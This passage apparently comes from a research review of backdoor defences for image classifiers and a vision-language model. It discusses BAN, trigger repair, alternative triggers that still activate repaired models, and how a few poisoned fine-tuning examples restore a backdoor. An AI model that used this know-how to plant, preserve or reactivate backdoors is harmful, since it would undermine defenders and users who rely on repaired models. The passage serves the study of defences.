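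The stored descriptions save time but can spread mistakes. If TRIM marks a harmless region as a trigger, it will remove similar regions from later images without testing them. In the test with the 24 by 24 patch, clean accuracy was 73% when TRIM required a similarity of 0.95 to reuse a decision, 62% at 0.90 and 25% at 0.80.

Speed also limits where a defender can use these methods. Februus takes 6 to 30 milliseconds per image and SentiNet about 2.5 seconds. With an image generator, TRIM takes about 7 seconds per ImageNet-10 image for repainting alone. Filling in from neighbouring pixels instead takes 20 milliseconds per region, but the main results on large photographs all use the generator.

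## What remains in the model after the known trigger is neutralised

Repairing the model avoids the delay of cleaning every image, but it is harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Most researchers judge a repair by the original trigger's attack success rate. A low rate could mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the original trigger no longer activates it.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that other patterns often still activate the backdoor after a repair. These patterns have high success rates, but it is less clear how much of that success depends on the backdoor.

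### Many patterns, one direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues compare a backdoored network to a hash function, which turns a long input into a short output. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, but a network has no such protection. ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features before its last layer assigns a class, so many different changes to the pixels can have the same effect on the features. If the trigger moves images into a region of feature space that the last layer classifies as "frog", other patterns may move them there too. The researchers call these patterns alternative triggers.

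To find out how the trigger moves the features, the researchers compute the average features of correctly classified images with and without it. The backdoor direction is

d = (average with trigger − average without trigger) / length of this difference

Suppose a network has three features, which respond to ships, frogs and the trigger. If clean ships average (3, 0, 0) and triggered ships average (3, 0, 4), the direction from clean to triggered is (0, 0, 1). Any change to the pixels that raises the third feature moves the image along this direction. Chan and Ong's poison signal, by contrast, is a direction in pixel space, so it describes one pattern.

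In a test with 100 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers left the pixels unchanged and moved the features along the backdoor direction. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger would have moved them, and to almost 100% at the full distance.

Despite the abstract's claim of a proof, the paper has only an informal argument that alternative triggers are inevitable, based on how the backdoored network compresses its input. A clean network compresses its input in the same way, so the argument doesn't show that backdoors make a network easier to fool.

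### BAN: disturbing the weights instead of the pixels

One of the repairs they tested already looks beyond the pixels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, detect a backdoor by disturbing the model's weights:

1. Change the weights and biases of each neuron by a small factor, up to 30% on CIFAR-10, choosing the changes that most increase the loss on clean images.
2. Find a small set of features in the last hidden layer that is enough to classify clean images correctly.
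3. Pass only the remaining features of the disturbed model to the last layer, and check whether it now assigns most clean images to one class.

In a clean model, the disturbance causes errors spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, it also affects the neurons that lead from the trigger to the target class, so more of the errors fall in that class. The defender doesn't have to reconstruct a pattern or assume anything about the trigger's area.

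Xu and colleagues tested three types of network on CIFAR-10, with 20 models of each type for each attack. On average, BAN correctly classified 97.2% of the models as clean or backdoored, compared with 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse found 115 of the 120 models with a small patch or a noise overlay, but none of the 60 with input-aware triggers. BAN found 59 of those 60.

The repair fine-tunes the model on 5% of the training data to minimise

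loss on clean images + 0.5 × loss on the same images with disturbed weights

The table shows the attack success rates on ResNet-18. Bpp is an attack that slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

| Attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning without disturbance | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Noise overlay | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Warping | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
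| Input-aware | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Bpp | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Average accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8% to 92.4%. Only the first two rows are good evidence that the disturbance helps, because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the other three backdoors. BAN was less successful on a transformer, a different type of network, where the noise overlay still worked on 26% of the images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs clean data and isn't guaranteed to remove the backdoor.

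### Alternative triggers before and after repair

Abad, Franch and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set with one of four triggers: a white 3 by 3 square, a cartoon overlay at 20% opacity, a warp or an input-aware pattern. To find alternative triggers, they optimised a small change to each image so that the model would predict the target class and the image's features would move along the backdoor direction.

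Besides BAN, they tested neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the backdoored model so that its inner layers respond to the same parts of an image as a clean model's. The table gives the success rates of the original and alternative triggers for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Before repair: original, alternative | After BAN: original, alternative | After distillation: original, alternative |
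|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.3%, 99.8% | 11.7%, 80.9% | 8.9%, 63.4% |
| Overlay | 84.0%, 99.5% | 9.4%, 87.5% | 7.9%, 79.1% |
| Warping | 60.3%, 100% | 8.6%, 82.0% | 10.4%, 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 88.3%, 92.4% | 21.1%, 74.2% | 10.4%, 85.0% |

On clean models, the original triggers appeared to succeed about 10% of the time, which is chance level. The repairs therefore neutralised nearly all of the original triggers, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on BAN, so they probably knew how to run it properly.

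The drop in the alternatives' success rates doesn't measure how much of the backdoor the repairs removed, because the search may have had a tighter limit after the repairs. Before the repairs, it could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The paper doesn't state the limit for the tests after BAN and distillation, and its default is only 8. The introduction also gives a success rate above 90% after repair, but none of the eight results in the table is that high.

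On the other datasets and on VGG-19, the researchers tested a third repair instead of BAN and distillation. They fine-tuned the models on images with the original trigger and the correct labels, as a defender could after recovering the trigger exactly. The original trigger's success rate fell to about chance for all attacks except the input-aware one. Alternative triggers often still worked, and a new search on the repaired models again found effective alternatives.

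### The missing comparison with clean models

Each alternative trigger in these experiments is made for a single image, like an adversarial example, and adversarial examples can fool a network that has no backdoor. Showing that the backdoor matters would require running the same search on clean models, with the same limit on the change to the image. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested their clean models only with the original triggers, so the paper lacks this comparison.

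This omission is more serious because an ordinary adversarial attack towards the target class, which ignored the backdoor direction, did about as well as their own search. With a limit of 32, it succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of the images for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that both methods reach the backdoor region, but it would also happen if the network were simply easy to fool.

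They also found that successful changes moved the features along the backdoor direction. This would be good evidence if the trigger affected only its own feature, as in the earlier example. In a real network, the trigger may also weaken the ship feature and strengthen the frog feature. If it shifts the three features by (−1, 2, 3), a change that raises only the frog feature is still partly aligned with that shift, with a cosine of 0.53. Any change that makes the network predict "frog" is therefore likely to show some alignment.

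When the researchers searched for changes that would produce any wrong class, the target class was among the least common results. They conclude that the backdoor region is not close to most clean images. This is a problem for the adaptive search over trigger sizes described earlier, which relies on such changes producing the target class unusually often.

### Tests that include clean models

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, made the missing comparison for a similar attack. They looked for a single small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on many images. The change could alter each pixel value by up to about 13 out of 255. The table shows the success rates, averaged across their attacks and repairs.

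| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| 18-layer ResNet, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| 18-layer ResNet, TinyImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

Repaired models were easier to fool than clean ones in every case, but by only 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested BAN and distillation on the same dataset with a similar network, and had success rates of 63% to 87%. They looked for a separate change for each image, which is easier than finding one that works on all of them, so these rates might be no higher than on a clean model, unless their limit on the changes was much lower. The 31-point gap on TinyImageNet is much better evidence that part of the backdoor remains.

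Zhu, Liang and Wu also selected the neurons most affected by the trigger and measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered images before and after the repair. They used a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Many repaired models still had high scores even though the original trigger hardly worked.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran into the same objection with their attack. They trained a small network to produce a change for each triggered image, with a limit of 16 out of 255, and found that the changes fooled clean models too. They then penalised changes that also fooled a substitute for a clean model, which they made by retraining a model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. After this, the changes raised the attack success rate on repaired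 models by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on clean models or on images without the original trigger. This is stronger evidence for a remaining backdoor than a high success rate alone, although it doesn't show that a completely different pattern would work.

There is good evidence that patterns other than the original trigger also work on unrepaired models. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked people to make patches from suspicious areas in a model's adversarial examples, without seeing the original trigger. Patches made with the best version of the method succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones. The same patch works on many images, so these patches are triggers in the usual sense. Sun and colleagues did not test whether they still work after a repair.

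### How easily the backdoor returns

A repaired model may also relearn its backdoor faster than a clean model would. Min and colleagues trained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. The original trigger's success rate returned to an average of about 82% after a pruning repair and 85% after a fine-tuning repair, while it stayed low in clean models. This matters if a customer later fine-tunes the repaired model on data that the attacker can poison.

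Models that Min and colleagues retrained on the real trigger with correct labels resisted this attack. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned, the backdoor's average success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the attempt to restore the backdoor. This is more encouraging than the results of Abad, Franch and colleagues for the same kind of repair. However, the two experiments measure different things, and a model that is slow to relearn a trigger can still be vulnerable to optimised changes.

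Retraining on a reconstructed trigger gave much less protection. Min and colleagues therefore developed a repair that also uses reconstructed triggers, but pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored model by calculating each training step at a point between the current weights and the backdoored ones. In the same setting, the backdoor's success rate was 4.6% after the attempt to restore it, almost as low as with the real trigger.

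*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a repair that removes directions associated with the backdoor from the weights. In a model that processes images and text, the backdoor returned more slowly after this repair than after pruning. After pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored the backdoor to a high success rate.

### Retraining on an estimated trigger

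In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) help explain why one reconstructed trigger may not be enough. They trained CIFAR-10 models with 51 different black-and-white 3-by-3-pixel triggers. Repeated searches on the same model found different patterns, some of which worked better than the original trigger. In a model trained with a checkerboard trigger, for instance, the inverted checkerboard also activated the backdoor.

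When Qiao and colleagues retrained a model on a single reconstructed pattern, the original trigger's success rate fell to between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the trigger and the run. They then trained a generator to produce many effective patterns and retrained on those, which reduced the range to 1.2–5.9%. Retraining on the original trigger gave an average success rate of 2.4%. They assumed that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size, so the method doesn't solve the problem of finding a trigger of unknown size.

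Neural Cleanse's unlearning also uses an estimated trigger, and Zhu, Liang and Wu tested it directly. It reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch to 2.0%, but their altered version of the patch succeeded 96.8% of the time. Clean models of this type had an average success rate of 85.0%, so only part of that success can be attributed to the backdoor. In four of the seven models, including those with overlay and warping triggers, the original trigger's success rate did not change after the defence. Neural Cleanse had probably not flagged these models, so it had no reconstructed trigger to unlearn.

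Repairs that rely only on clean data work partly because the trigger is absent from those data, so they can fail when the trigger also occurs in ordinary images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such patterns as triggers in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. The attack success rate stayed above 96% after they trained a new model to imitate the backdoored one on clean data.

Nobody has published a test of alternative triggers or relearning on Chan and Ong's repaired models, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Adding the poison signal to the training images is a form of retraining on an estimated trigger and could leave the same weaknesses as Neural Cleanse does. But Chan and Ong also relabel the poisoned images they find, which makes their repair closer to the one that resisted relearning in Min and colleagues' experiments. Even a few poisoned images that the filter misses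 might preserve part of the backdoor.
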